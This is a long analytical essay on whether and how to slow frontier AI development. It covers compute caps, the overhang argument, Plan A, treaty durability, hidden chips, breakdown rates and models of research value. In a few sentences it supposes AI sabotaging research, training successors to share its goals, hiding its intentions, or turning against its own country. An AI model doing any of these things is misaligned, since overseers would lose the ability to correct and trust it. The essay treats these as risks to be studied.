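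Slower growth in computing power could have a large effect too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a level that was two years away would take four years to reach. But the model excludes an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project.

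Despite the larger estimate for a cap, project staff elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as only similarly good to waiting periods or slightly better. They would support whichever is easier to get adopted, but would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research from the first day, while a waiting period takes longer to have an effect (in the example above, it doesn't delay the first model at all) but has longer-term benefits.

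This is a change from August, when the AI Futures Project recommended choosing only one of them. Its options for American companies were:

1. **A temporary pause on improving frontier models.** Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
2. **Minimum shares for other uses.** With 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, at most 5% would remain for improving models.
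3. **A limit on the AI used for research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors would check, for instance, that a company's activities carried less than a 1% existential risk per month.

The nine-month limit would be far stricter than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. It would also postpone when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, a benefit the estimates of delay leave out. The risk limit has no predictable length, because companies could move faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety. Even a monthly risk of 1% adds up to about 11% over a year.

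In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that waiting periods are no easier to enforce than caps, because inspectors need an account of all of a company's computing power either way. If they checked only which model the company was using, it could use a forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring. In the web version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think auditors could keep the error in such an account to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% for capability research could be using 21%.

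The delay also depends on where the computing power for safety research comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not. A law that only required more safety research might therefore cause no delay.

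Gan nevertheless finds that such a law could be worth having. In the model, early safety research at customers' expense cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result of the best tested rule that also slows capabilities. This finding seriously challenges the idea that delay matters most, but it depends on how far extra computing power can make up for a lack of serial time in safety research.

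### The overhang argument

So far the delay has come from slower progress while a rule is in force. Critics of pausing also worry about what happens when the rule ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder, though he is more open to controlling the speed of progress. The overhang argument gives one way a pause could leave the world in a worse position:

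1. A rule stops companies from training stronger models, but they keep buying chips and finding better methods.
2. The rule ends, or a company finds a way around it.
3. Companies put the accumulated chips and methods to use at once, and capabilities rise faster than they would have without the pause.
4. This wins back part of the delay, and researchers have less time with each new level of capability before the next one arrives.

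By a rough calculation, a twelve-month pause could delay the end of an intelligence explosion by only about six months, if the explosion would otherwise take a year. The AI Futures Project's model has computing power growing by about 180% a year, according to ronbodkin, so a company would have 2.8 times as much after the pause. The project also estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which implies that 2.8 times would make it about twice as fast. The explosion would then take about six months instead of a year, offsetting half of the pause.

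The six months are also less useful than they seem, because safety researchers have gained a year with existing models but lost half of the year they would have spent watching the most dangerous systems develop.

One reply is that governments can limit chips as well as training. If the stock of computing power did not grow during the pause, the explosion would still take a year, and the pause would delay it by the full twelve months, leaving aside improvements in software.

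Another reply is that companies would recover only part of the lost time. Even in this calculation, they recover only half of the year. More chips let companies run more experiments at once, but some steps in capability research have to happen one after another. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause if they couldn't use them to train stronger models.

The catch-up would also be smaller if the rule ended gradually. A government could raise the limit in steps and wait after each one to see what the new models can do. The pause would then be followed by a slowdown. The government would have to resist pressure from companies with large numbers of idle chips.

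Ending a cap on research suddenly would be especially disruptive. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would keep earning money from customers and buying chips to serve them. If the 15% cap disappeared overnight and the share for research returned to 64%, research would have more than four times the computing power it had the day before. Waiting periods cause less disruption. In annawang's version, companies can keep training during the wait, because delaying training would let better algorithms pile up unused.

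### Computing power built up during an international deal

Plan A makes the overhang worry much more serious because it deliberately lets computing power grow while holding software back. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then building wooden structures to study it. If the fire got past the gates, it would spread far faster than before.

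Under the plan, software progress stops around 2030. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the project's estimate of how computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion, Davidson works out what would happen if the deal broke down:

| When the deal breaks down | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year |
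|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Software adds to the problem. Under the deal, companies could keep studying new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable, since each side would fear that another might reach superintelligence within a week.

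A breakdown of the deal would not necessarily cancel the delay. Suppose the explosion would have begun in January 2030 and produced superintelligence a year later. If the deal failed in January 2033 and the explosion then took two weeks, superintelligence would still come two years later than without the deal, but people would have two weeks to deal with the explosion instead of a year.

How bad this trade is depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster cannot make things much worse. But if the risk is 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, Plan A could create the explosion it was supposed to control.

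The AI Futures Project knew of this objection before it published Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* refers to the project's answer, "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country started a secret intelligence explosion, it would lose its chips.

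Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and the explosion could be over by then. He worries even more that the wronged country would not carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to accept the loss of its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and it might prefer to race. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would have to lose their chip factories and much of their robotic industry too.

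His alternative reverses the plan by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Much less computing power would then be available if the deal failed. But extra computing power allows large models that reason in readable text, whereas software progress may favour smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Software is also easier to leak to secret projects. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he would start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if software progress proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that had become valuable.

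## How long could a slowdown hold?

Davidson worked out what would happen if Plan A's deal failed in 2033 or 2040. How likely the deal is to fail by then is a separate question. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run Plan S, the complete stop, could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Some critics of pausing fear the opposite, that a stop meant to last six months would still be in force decades later. We can weigh these worries by supposing that a slowdown has already begun.

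### Rivals, politics and money

Developers who slow down lose ground to any who don't, so a partial slowdown comes under more pressure the longer it lasts. Discussing this problem among American companies in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht points out that some frontier developers have not agreed to slow down, and that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains as without a slowdown. The others would be giving up their lead for very little extra safety. He wants the government to write any industry agreement into law so that nobody can defect, but the president might instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

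China is the rival that American politicians mention most. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese experts in the article suspect that American calls to slow down are another attempt to contain China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reaction probably reflects the state of relations between the two countries and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers.

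Some of these politicians would have to change their minds before an international slowdown could begin, and they or their successors could later withdraw their support.

Investors would also want the slowdown to end. *Financial costs of an AI pause* models a two-year international pause starting in 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500 index of American shares immediately falls by 28%, and frontier AI companies lose about 69% of their value. After a year the index is down by about 18%. The length of the pause hardly affects the initial fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. If this is right, financial pressure would be strongest at the beginning, and a government that held out for the first year would find the second easier. But the percentages depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions, as the post acknowledges. The post also predicts moderate political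 pressure to weaken the pause, and opposing pressure from voters who fear losing their jobs to AI.

### How earlier agreements ended

Slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But some nuclear treaties lasted a long time once they were in force. The table compares two of them with the Iran nuclear deal and two pauses in biology.

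| Arrangement | In effect | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (limits on American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear weapons) | December 1994 to December 2009 | 15 years | Its term ran out |
| New START (lower limits) | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 years | Its term ran out, three years after Russia suspended participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | 2 years 4 months | The United States withdrew |
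| Voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| US funding pause for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | The government adopted a review procedure |

START and New START limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for about thirty years, apart from a fourteen-month gap. But New START was in force for fifteen years and had on-site inspections for only nine, because they stopped in March 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, with the limits still formally in force but no inspectors in the data centres.

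The Iran deal ended much sooner. After a change of president, the United States withdrew, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The other parties tried to preserve the deal, but Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. *AI breakout time* (2026), which proposes an AI pause modelled on the deal, attributes the deal's breakdown to domestic and geopolitical pressures that had little to do with its design. That is a fair defence of the design, but a well-designed AI pause would face the same kind of pressures, and they could end it just as quickly.

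Both biology pauses ended because people had worked out how to let the research go ahead. Most advocates of a conditional halt on AI hope it would end the same way. But the biology pauses were much easier to keep than an AI halt would be. One relied on a small scientific community, and the other applied only to research that the US government paid for. Nobody expected a country that ignored the pauses to gain a decisive military advantage.

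AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make a deal last longer. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that a country's own AI might well turn against it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. A president could also use superintelligence to take over at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. Each country therefore has reasons to hold back even if it doesn't trust the other.

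Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, adjusting their plans as circumstances changed. This arrangement would probably survive surprises better than a treaty with fixed terms. But the wartime alliance lasted only about four years and fell apart once the common enemy was defeated. An AI deal might fall apart even sooner if one government stopped believing in the danger.

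### Hidden chips

A government could also stay in the deal and cheat. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and manufacturers' sales records would help trace the rest. In the interview, Kokotajlo says about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

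The remaining 1.5% could go to a secret military project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. In the same scenario, an open race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, only about a year after the pause begins. The secret project would take longer mainly because it has far fewer chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the start of 2029, the whole world has the equivalent of about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about a two-hundredth as much computing power for research.

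A rough calculation suggests that the estimate of ten to fifteen years is not especially optimistic. If ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster, as the project estimates, then a secret programme with a two-hundredth of the computing power would be about forty times slower, and would need forty years to make a year's progress. The estimate therefore leaves room for a lot of outside help, such as algorithms that other countries publish under the deal.

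The estimate depends heavily on how many of the chips inspectors find. If they found only 95%, a secret programme could have more than three times as many chips. By the same rule, it would work more than twice as fast, and the ten years would shrink to between four and five. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that members of its team had different intuitions about secret programmes and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

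Inspection might improve during the deal. Alexander reports that the technology to monitor declared data centres could be ready in one or two years. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 there will be better lie detectors and better ways to inspect computers without revealing their owners' secrets. It thinks these could rule out a secret programme with high confidence. A deal that lasted a decade might then be safer from cheating than it was at the start.

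Hidden chips are a bigger threat to a complete stop (Plan S) than to Plan A. Under Plan A, the declared AI companies keep improving their systems, which makes it harder for a small secret programme to gain an advantage. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a secret programme with 100,000 chips that makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient between 2030 and 2040. If everyone else had stopped in 2030, that programme might be only a few years from automating AI research, with no stronger AI elsewhere to counter it.

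### Cheaper chips and better methods

Even if nobody cheats at first, a slowdown gets harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build. Alexander notes that an AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later need only a university laboratory's hardware. Once a dangerous AI can be trained on so little hardware, countries that don't trust each other can no longer rely on inspectors to confirm that nobody is building one.

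This could happen within the lifetime of a long pause. In a 2023 argument against an indefinite pause, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued algorithmic innovations) cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If the same rate applied to general-purpose AI, a training run that needs twenty times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over three years. If a ban on research slowed progress to half that rate, it would take six and a half years.

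Chips have improved more slowly. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett therefore thinks that if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive to produce, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

A ban could also slow the progress itself, because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on unusually few companies. As *AI breakout time* explains, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on a single German company for the optics. A government could control this supply chain much more easily than it could control ideas. One member of the Lightcone team, which helped produce *AI 2040*, thinks that severe limits on the supply of chips might buy 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving slowly. Some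 commenters on the plan would go further and destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them.

*AI breakout time* suggests basing limits on breakout time so that they stay effective as methods improve. Breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the AI the rules allow to gravely dangerous AI. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that governments would probably still have a year to react if the estimate were badly wrong. If someone leaked a better method, the authority in charge would lower the limit and might order companies to destroy their best permitted model.

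This would stop the limit from becoming useless without anyone noticing, but it would be politically very difficult. According to the post, AI is only one or two years from fully automating its own development, so a two-year breakout time would mean destroying some existing models, including GPT-6. Each later leak could require companies and their customers to give up something they had been allowed to keep, and governments would have to win support for the pause again each time.

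### Pauses that outlast their purpose

Barnett worried more about a pause that nobody could end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. By advanced AI he meant systems able to do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. The ten years refer to the delay, so the restrictions themselves might last longer. His estimate also accounts for the possibility that no restrictions are ever imposed, so it would presumably be higher if a pause had already started.

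He describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that companies could build it in theory but not in practice, much as American nuclear power has barely grown since 1990.

Governments might extend a temporary pause because they see no safe moment to lift it. If companies must prove that a model is safe, they would have to show that it is not hiding its intentions, and Barnett doubted that anyone could do this within decades. Officials might also fear the overhang built up during the pause. By then the pause could have gained new supporters, such as people whose jobs it protects.

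Barnett's main example of an extended pause is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month suspension of its plan to keep old reactors running longer. Parliament then voted to close all the reactors, and the last ones shut in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had decided to keep the reactors running longer only a few months before the accident. The pause largely returned the country to an earlier policy, so it is weaker evidence that a short pause becomes permanent by itself.

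He also cites the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 and became law in 1963, but it collapsed between those years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty, still in force, that banned all tests except those underground. An AI slowdown could also collapse early and be followed by a lasting agreement, but only if the race in between did no irreversible damage.

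Barnett thought it would be hard to keep AI restricted for more than a few decades, because a country that left the agreement could become enormously rich. That is a much stronger temptation than the one that leads some countries to act as tax havens. He concluded that only something like a global police state could plausibly keep countries from leaving for that long. Defenders of pausing answered that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting such a state. If they are right, a permanent ban is unlikely, and the pause of thirty years or more that Yudkowsky suggested would also be very hard to achieve.

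Plan A could also last longer than planned. Rodriguez and Cox report that it lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The deal might then run well past 2040, by which time AI would be cheaper to build and a secret programme would have had a decade to work.

There appears to be no later published forecast of how long an AI pause would last. The closest forecasts are about whether a pause would happen. Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026, and the 85 forecasters gave it a 2.5% chance. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The two years in *Financial costs of an AI pause* are an assumption, though the post predicts that there will be no consensus for pausing until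 alignment is solved. So the best available estimate is still Barnett's very wide range from 2023.

### Breakdown rates

Without good forecasts, it helps to work through what different assumptions would imply. The breakdown rate is the chance per year that a slowdown collapses or is abandoned before its purpose is met. If the rate *r* is constant:

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*rt*)

If a slowdown ends at a rate of 10% a year, it lasts ten years on average. Half of such slowdowns would end within 6.9 years, but a few would last several decades, which raises the average. The chance of a slowdown lasting at least ten years is 37%.

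A constant breakdown rate is simple, but it assumes that we know what kind of deal we have. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds. A fragile deal, like one that the next government abandons, has a constant breakdown rate of 50% a year and lasts two years on average. A durable deal has a constant rate of 2% a year and lasts fifty years on average. Nobody can tell at the start which kind a deal is.

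The average length is now 26 years, but the median is 4.8. A planner who heard only the average might approve a 20-year research programme, although the deal has only about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

Most fragile deals collapse within five years, so a deal still in force by then is about 92% likely to be durable. An outside observer's estimate of the breakdown rate therefore falls from 26% a year at the start to about 6% a year after five years, even if the deal itself has not become any stronger.

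Hidden chips and more efficient methods would instead raise the rate. In the last column of the table, the rate starts at 2% a year and rises by two percentage points every year. All three columns are illustrations, and none of the rates comes from data.

| Years since the slowdown began | Chance of survival at a constant 10% | Chance if it may be fragile or durable | Chance if the rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
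| 1 | 90% | 79% | 97% |
| 2 | 82% | 66% | 92% |
| 5 | 61% | 49% | 70% |
| 7 | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| 10 | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 34% | 1% |

If dangerous AI is three years away, a ten-year research programme needs a seven-year delay. Its chance of getting enough time is about half under each of the three assumptions, provided that each year of the slowdown delays dangerous AI by a full year. For a programme that needs a twenty-year delay, the chance ranges from 1% to 34%, depending on the assumption.

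The assumptions also lead to different plans once a deal has lasted five years. If the main danger was a change of government, and the deal has survived one, researchers have good reason to begin work that will take another decade. If the main danger is that AI keeps getting cheaper to build in secret, the deal is at greater risk than when it began, and researchers should try to finish what they can. The AI Futures Project puts considerable weight on the second danger, which is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

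## How does the value of research change with each added year?

The value of a slowdown depends on what researchers can do with the time, as well as on how long it lasts. If a deal fails after three years, one team may have gotten most of what it needed and another team nothing.

The value of research can grow with added time in three ways. With diminishing returns, the early years bring most of the gain and each later year adds less. With a threshold, nobody can use the research until it is complete. With an S-curve, the value grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. People who expect alignment research to follow different curves will disagree about how long a pause should be, even if they agree about the danger.

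### Solving the easy problems first

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, asked how anyone could compare research projects when nobody knows how hard the problems are. For a whole field, he proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", in which each doubling of total effort brings about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt derives it roughly as follows:

1. Problems differ enormously in difficulty, and about as many take 10 to 100 days of work as take 100 to 1,000.
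2. Hard problems are, on average, no more valuable than easy ones.
3. Researchers solve the easy ones first.
4. Each further batch of problems therefore takes about ten times as much work as the last, for about the same benefit.

In one of his examples, each problem takes 5% more work than the one before. If the first takes one unit of work, researchers who start with the easiest will have solved about 49 problems after 200 units, 62 after 400 and 76 after 800. Each doubling of the work adds about 14 problems. If researchers can't tell which problems are easy, and so work on all of them at once, their returns fall somewhat more slowly.

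The law is about total effort, and a year of pause can add a lot or a little. If a field has done ten years of work and its staff doesn't grow, doubling its total effort takes another ten years. If its total effort doubles every two years, then every two years of pause bring the same benefit as the two before. Cotton-Barratt points to American drug approvals, which have grown at a roughly steady pace while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. So a safety field that kept growing during a pause could make steady progress even though each researcher achieved less.

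The logarithmic law fits new fields less well. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If alignment research, which is still young, follows this pattern, four times the effort would double the results, and the gains would shrink more slowly than the logarithmic law implies.

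*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how fast research gets harder by dividing the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers. This ratio, called research productivity, has halved about every 13 years in the American economy since the 1930s. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The rate of decline varies widely by field, with productivity halving about every 20 years in developing new kinds of drugs and, on one measure, every seven years in breast cancer research.

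Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas have become harder to find. They matched patents to data on all American private-sector employers and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 0.26% more patents. By 2016, it was associated with 0.48% more. This evidence suggests that firms still find ideas as easily as before and that something else is holding growth back. But patents cover only some ideas, as the paper acknowledges, and the ideas that matter most for growth might not be patented.

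Both studies are weak evidence about safety research, which produces neither economic growth nor many patents. Still, even the more pessimistic study gives little reason to expect research productivity to fall steeply during a short pause. If productivity halves every 13 years, it falls by only about 15% in three. The easy results might run out much faster in a small, young field, but these figures are not evidence of that.

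Later years can also add less even if the problem never gets harder. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a solution each year it looks. A tenth year of work is worth less than a first, because the team has probably found the solution by then.

### Research that is useless until it is complete

Cotton-Barratt starts with a single problem that has a threshold, where a certain amount of work solves it completely and anything less achieves nothing. A mathematical proof that a system is safe would be like this, since it proves nothing until someone supplies the last step.

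Adding researchers can get a large amount of work done sooner, but steps that must be done in order set a minimum number of years. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which can run at the same time but don't go faster with more people. Forty people could then finish everything in 25 years, and even ten thousand could not finish sooner.

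Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who speed up AI capabilities to learn more about alignment. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the world gets all 900 years of the shareable research in exchange. The value of a pause can also change abruptly in the model. If dangerous AI were 24 years away, one extra year would be enough to finish the work. If it were three years away, a ten-year delay would still leave the work twelve years short.

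The numbers are invented, but Soares does think serial time is the bottleneck. He expects theoretical work to be the hardest to divide, because someone has to find the right concepts before others can build on them. He thinks that in some fields of mathematics and physics, a better theory came only after a new generation had learned a half-finished one. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once.

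One commenter on the post objected that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can speed up a lot with more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. A third suggested that rough practical know-how about alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level, which could then help improve that know-how before anyone built stronger AI.

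Ord is less certain of serial depth than of his other reasons for starting work early, and he notes that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. I would not rely much on those examples, because a company building a product usually knows roughly what steps are needed. But they show how little evidence there is for a figure like 25 years. Whether a pause of two or three years would be enough depends heavily on how much of alignment turns out to be theory.

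### Slow starts and S-curves

Nobody knows how much research alignment requires. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who has funded AI safety research for many years, writes that alignment needs scientific breakthroughs he can't put a timeline on, and that even decades might not be enough.

If the work might take anywhere from six to ten years, each year in that range has some chance of being the one that completes it. The expected value of the research therefore rises gradually over those years instead of jumping all at once, even though the research is useless until it is finished.

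How steep the slope is depends on how much we know. Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple formula for problems whose difficulty is uncertain even to within a factor of ten. If a team will need between *x* and *y* years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer, then

chance of success within *z* years = log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*)

If the work is expected to take between 2 and 32 years, with a 25% chance of success after four years, 50% after eight and 75% after sixteen, the first two years add nothing and each later year adds less than the one before. Before the work begins, great uncertainty about a threshold therefore looks much like diminishing returns. If researchers knew instead that the work would take about eight years, give or take two, the chance of success would follow an S-curve, rising fastest around the eighth year.

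The team also learns from failing. At the start, it has about a 4% chance of succeeding in the ninth year. If eight years pass without success, that chance rises to 8.5%, because the team has ruled out the possibility that the problem was easier. So a long run of failure is a weaker reason to give up than it seems, provided the upper limit of 32 years is right. The formula doesn't account for problems that turn out to be impossible.

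Training researchers can also produce an S-curve. Ord thinks an hour spent early on encouraging others to join a cause could lead to a hundred hours of work later. This growth compounds until the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and then it levels off. A doctorate often takes about five years, so if governments funded a thousand new doctoral places on the first day of a two-year pause, few of those students would finish before it ended. Experienced researchers would also spend some of the pause teaching them.

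The value of research can also grow slowly at first because several results are needed together. Suppose safety requires solutions to four separate problems, and each independently has a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/2) of being solved within *t* years. For any one problem, the first year is the most valuable. But the chance of solving all four is 2% after one year, 16% after two, 36% after three and 56% after four, with the third year adding the most, slightly more than the fourth.

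### Two programmes and three pauses

A made-up example shows how much these curves matter. Dangerous AI is three years away, and each year of pause delays it by a full year. Funders can support two research programmes:

- **Programme 1** has diminishing returns. Its chance of success within *t* years is 0.3(1 − e^(−*t*/2)).
- **Programme 2** has a threshold. Its chance of success is 0.3 if it gets at least eight years, and zero otherwise.

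One way to read the formula for Programme 1 is that its approach has a 30% chance of being workable. If it is workable, researchers find the solution at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, so finding it takes two years on average.

Without a pause, Programme 1 has a 0.233 chance of success and Programme 2 has none. The table gives the increase in each chance.

| Added pause | Total time | Gain for Programme 1 | Gain for Programme 2 |
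|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 0.015 | 0 |
| 3 years | 6 years | 0.052 | 0 |
| 10 years | 13 years | 0.066 | 0.3 |

Programme 1 gets nearly four-fifths of its possible gain from a three-year pause. Extending the pause from three years to ten adds about as much as the first six months. If most safety research has similarly diminishing returns, there is a good case for modest pauses. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

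Programme 2 gains nothing from either of the shorter pauses, but from the longest it gains more than four times as much as Programme 1. The whole gain comes when the pause reaches five years, and the remaining five years add nothing.

Programme 1 gains little partly because it was already likely to succeed if its approach worked. If dangerous AI were one year away instead of three, a three-year pause would raise its chance of success by 0.14. Short pauses help this kind of research more when dangerous AI is closer.

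### Why the average length misleads

Nobody can be sure that a pause planned for five years will last exactly that long. If a pause has a constant breakdown rate of 20% a year, it lasts five years on average, and its chance of lasting at least *d* years is e^(−*d*/5).

Programme 2 needs five extra years, and the pause has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, so its expected gain is 0.3 × 0.37, or about 0.11. Looking up the pause's average length in the table would give 0.3 instead.

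Treating the uncertain pause as exactly five years long can also understate its value. If Programme 2 needed nine years instead of eight, a pause of exactly five years would be useless to it. But the uncertain pause has a 30% chance of lasting the necessary six years, so the expected gain is about 0.09.

| Programme | Gain if the pause lasts exactly 5 years | Gain if it lasts 5 years on average |
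|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Programme 2, needing 8 years | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Programme 2, needing 9 years | 0 | 0.09 |

For research with a threshold, the useful number is the chance that the pause lasts long enough to reach it. If Programme 2 needs one more year of work, it loses all its value under an exact five-year pause, but less than a fifth under the uncertain pause.

Programme 1 is less sensitive to the length of the pause, but using the average length still overstates its expected gain. Very short pauses greatly reduce the gain, and very long ones don't make up for this because the later years add little.

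Ord gives a similar warning about AI forecasts in *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast had 2028 as the most likely year for AI to become as good as the top human experts, but he put the chance of this happening by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and he gave more than a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050. Planning for any one of these dates would ignore most of the possibilities.

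Ord applies this to his own work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then. He therefore counts a new book at 80% of its full value, the same calculation as for Programme 2. In *Broad Timelines* he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI transforms the world first.

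His timelines are much longer than the three years in the example, which also affects the value of a pause. If there were a one in five chance that dangerous AI was more than eight years away without a pause, Programme 2 would already have a 0.06 chance of success. Even a very long pause could then add only 0.24 to that chance.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The threshold in Programme 2 is probably too sharp, because an unfinished programme often produces something useful. Suppose four years of work would produce a partial result with a 0.05 chance of being enough by itself. A three-year pause would then raise the programme's chance of success by 0.05, almost as much as for Programme 1, which removes most of the case for ignoring short pauses.

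But people can easily be too optimistic about partial results. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case solving the other parts helps very little. A team that has finished six of eight planned steps may have left the two hardest until last.

Uncertainty about the programme's exact length has little effect on the expected gain. Suppose eight years is only the most likely length, with a 40% chance, while seven and nine years have a 20% chance each and six and ten years have a 10% chance each. With the pause that lasts five years on average, the expected gain is still about 0.11, because the chance of finishing early roughly balances the chance of finishing late.

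Funding could matter much more. A long pause might make the danger seem less urgent, and Ord worries that people who warn about AI could lose credibility if years pass without the changes they predicted. AI companies employ many safety researchers, and investors would probably give those companies less money during a pause. If funding halved when the pause began and both programmes ran at half speed, Programme 1's expected gain would fall from 0.048 to 0.037. Programme 2's would fall from 0.11 to 0.04, because it would need the pause to last ten years.

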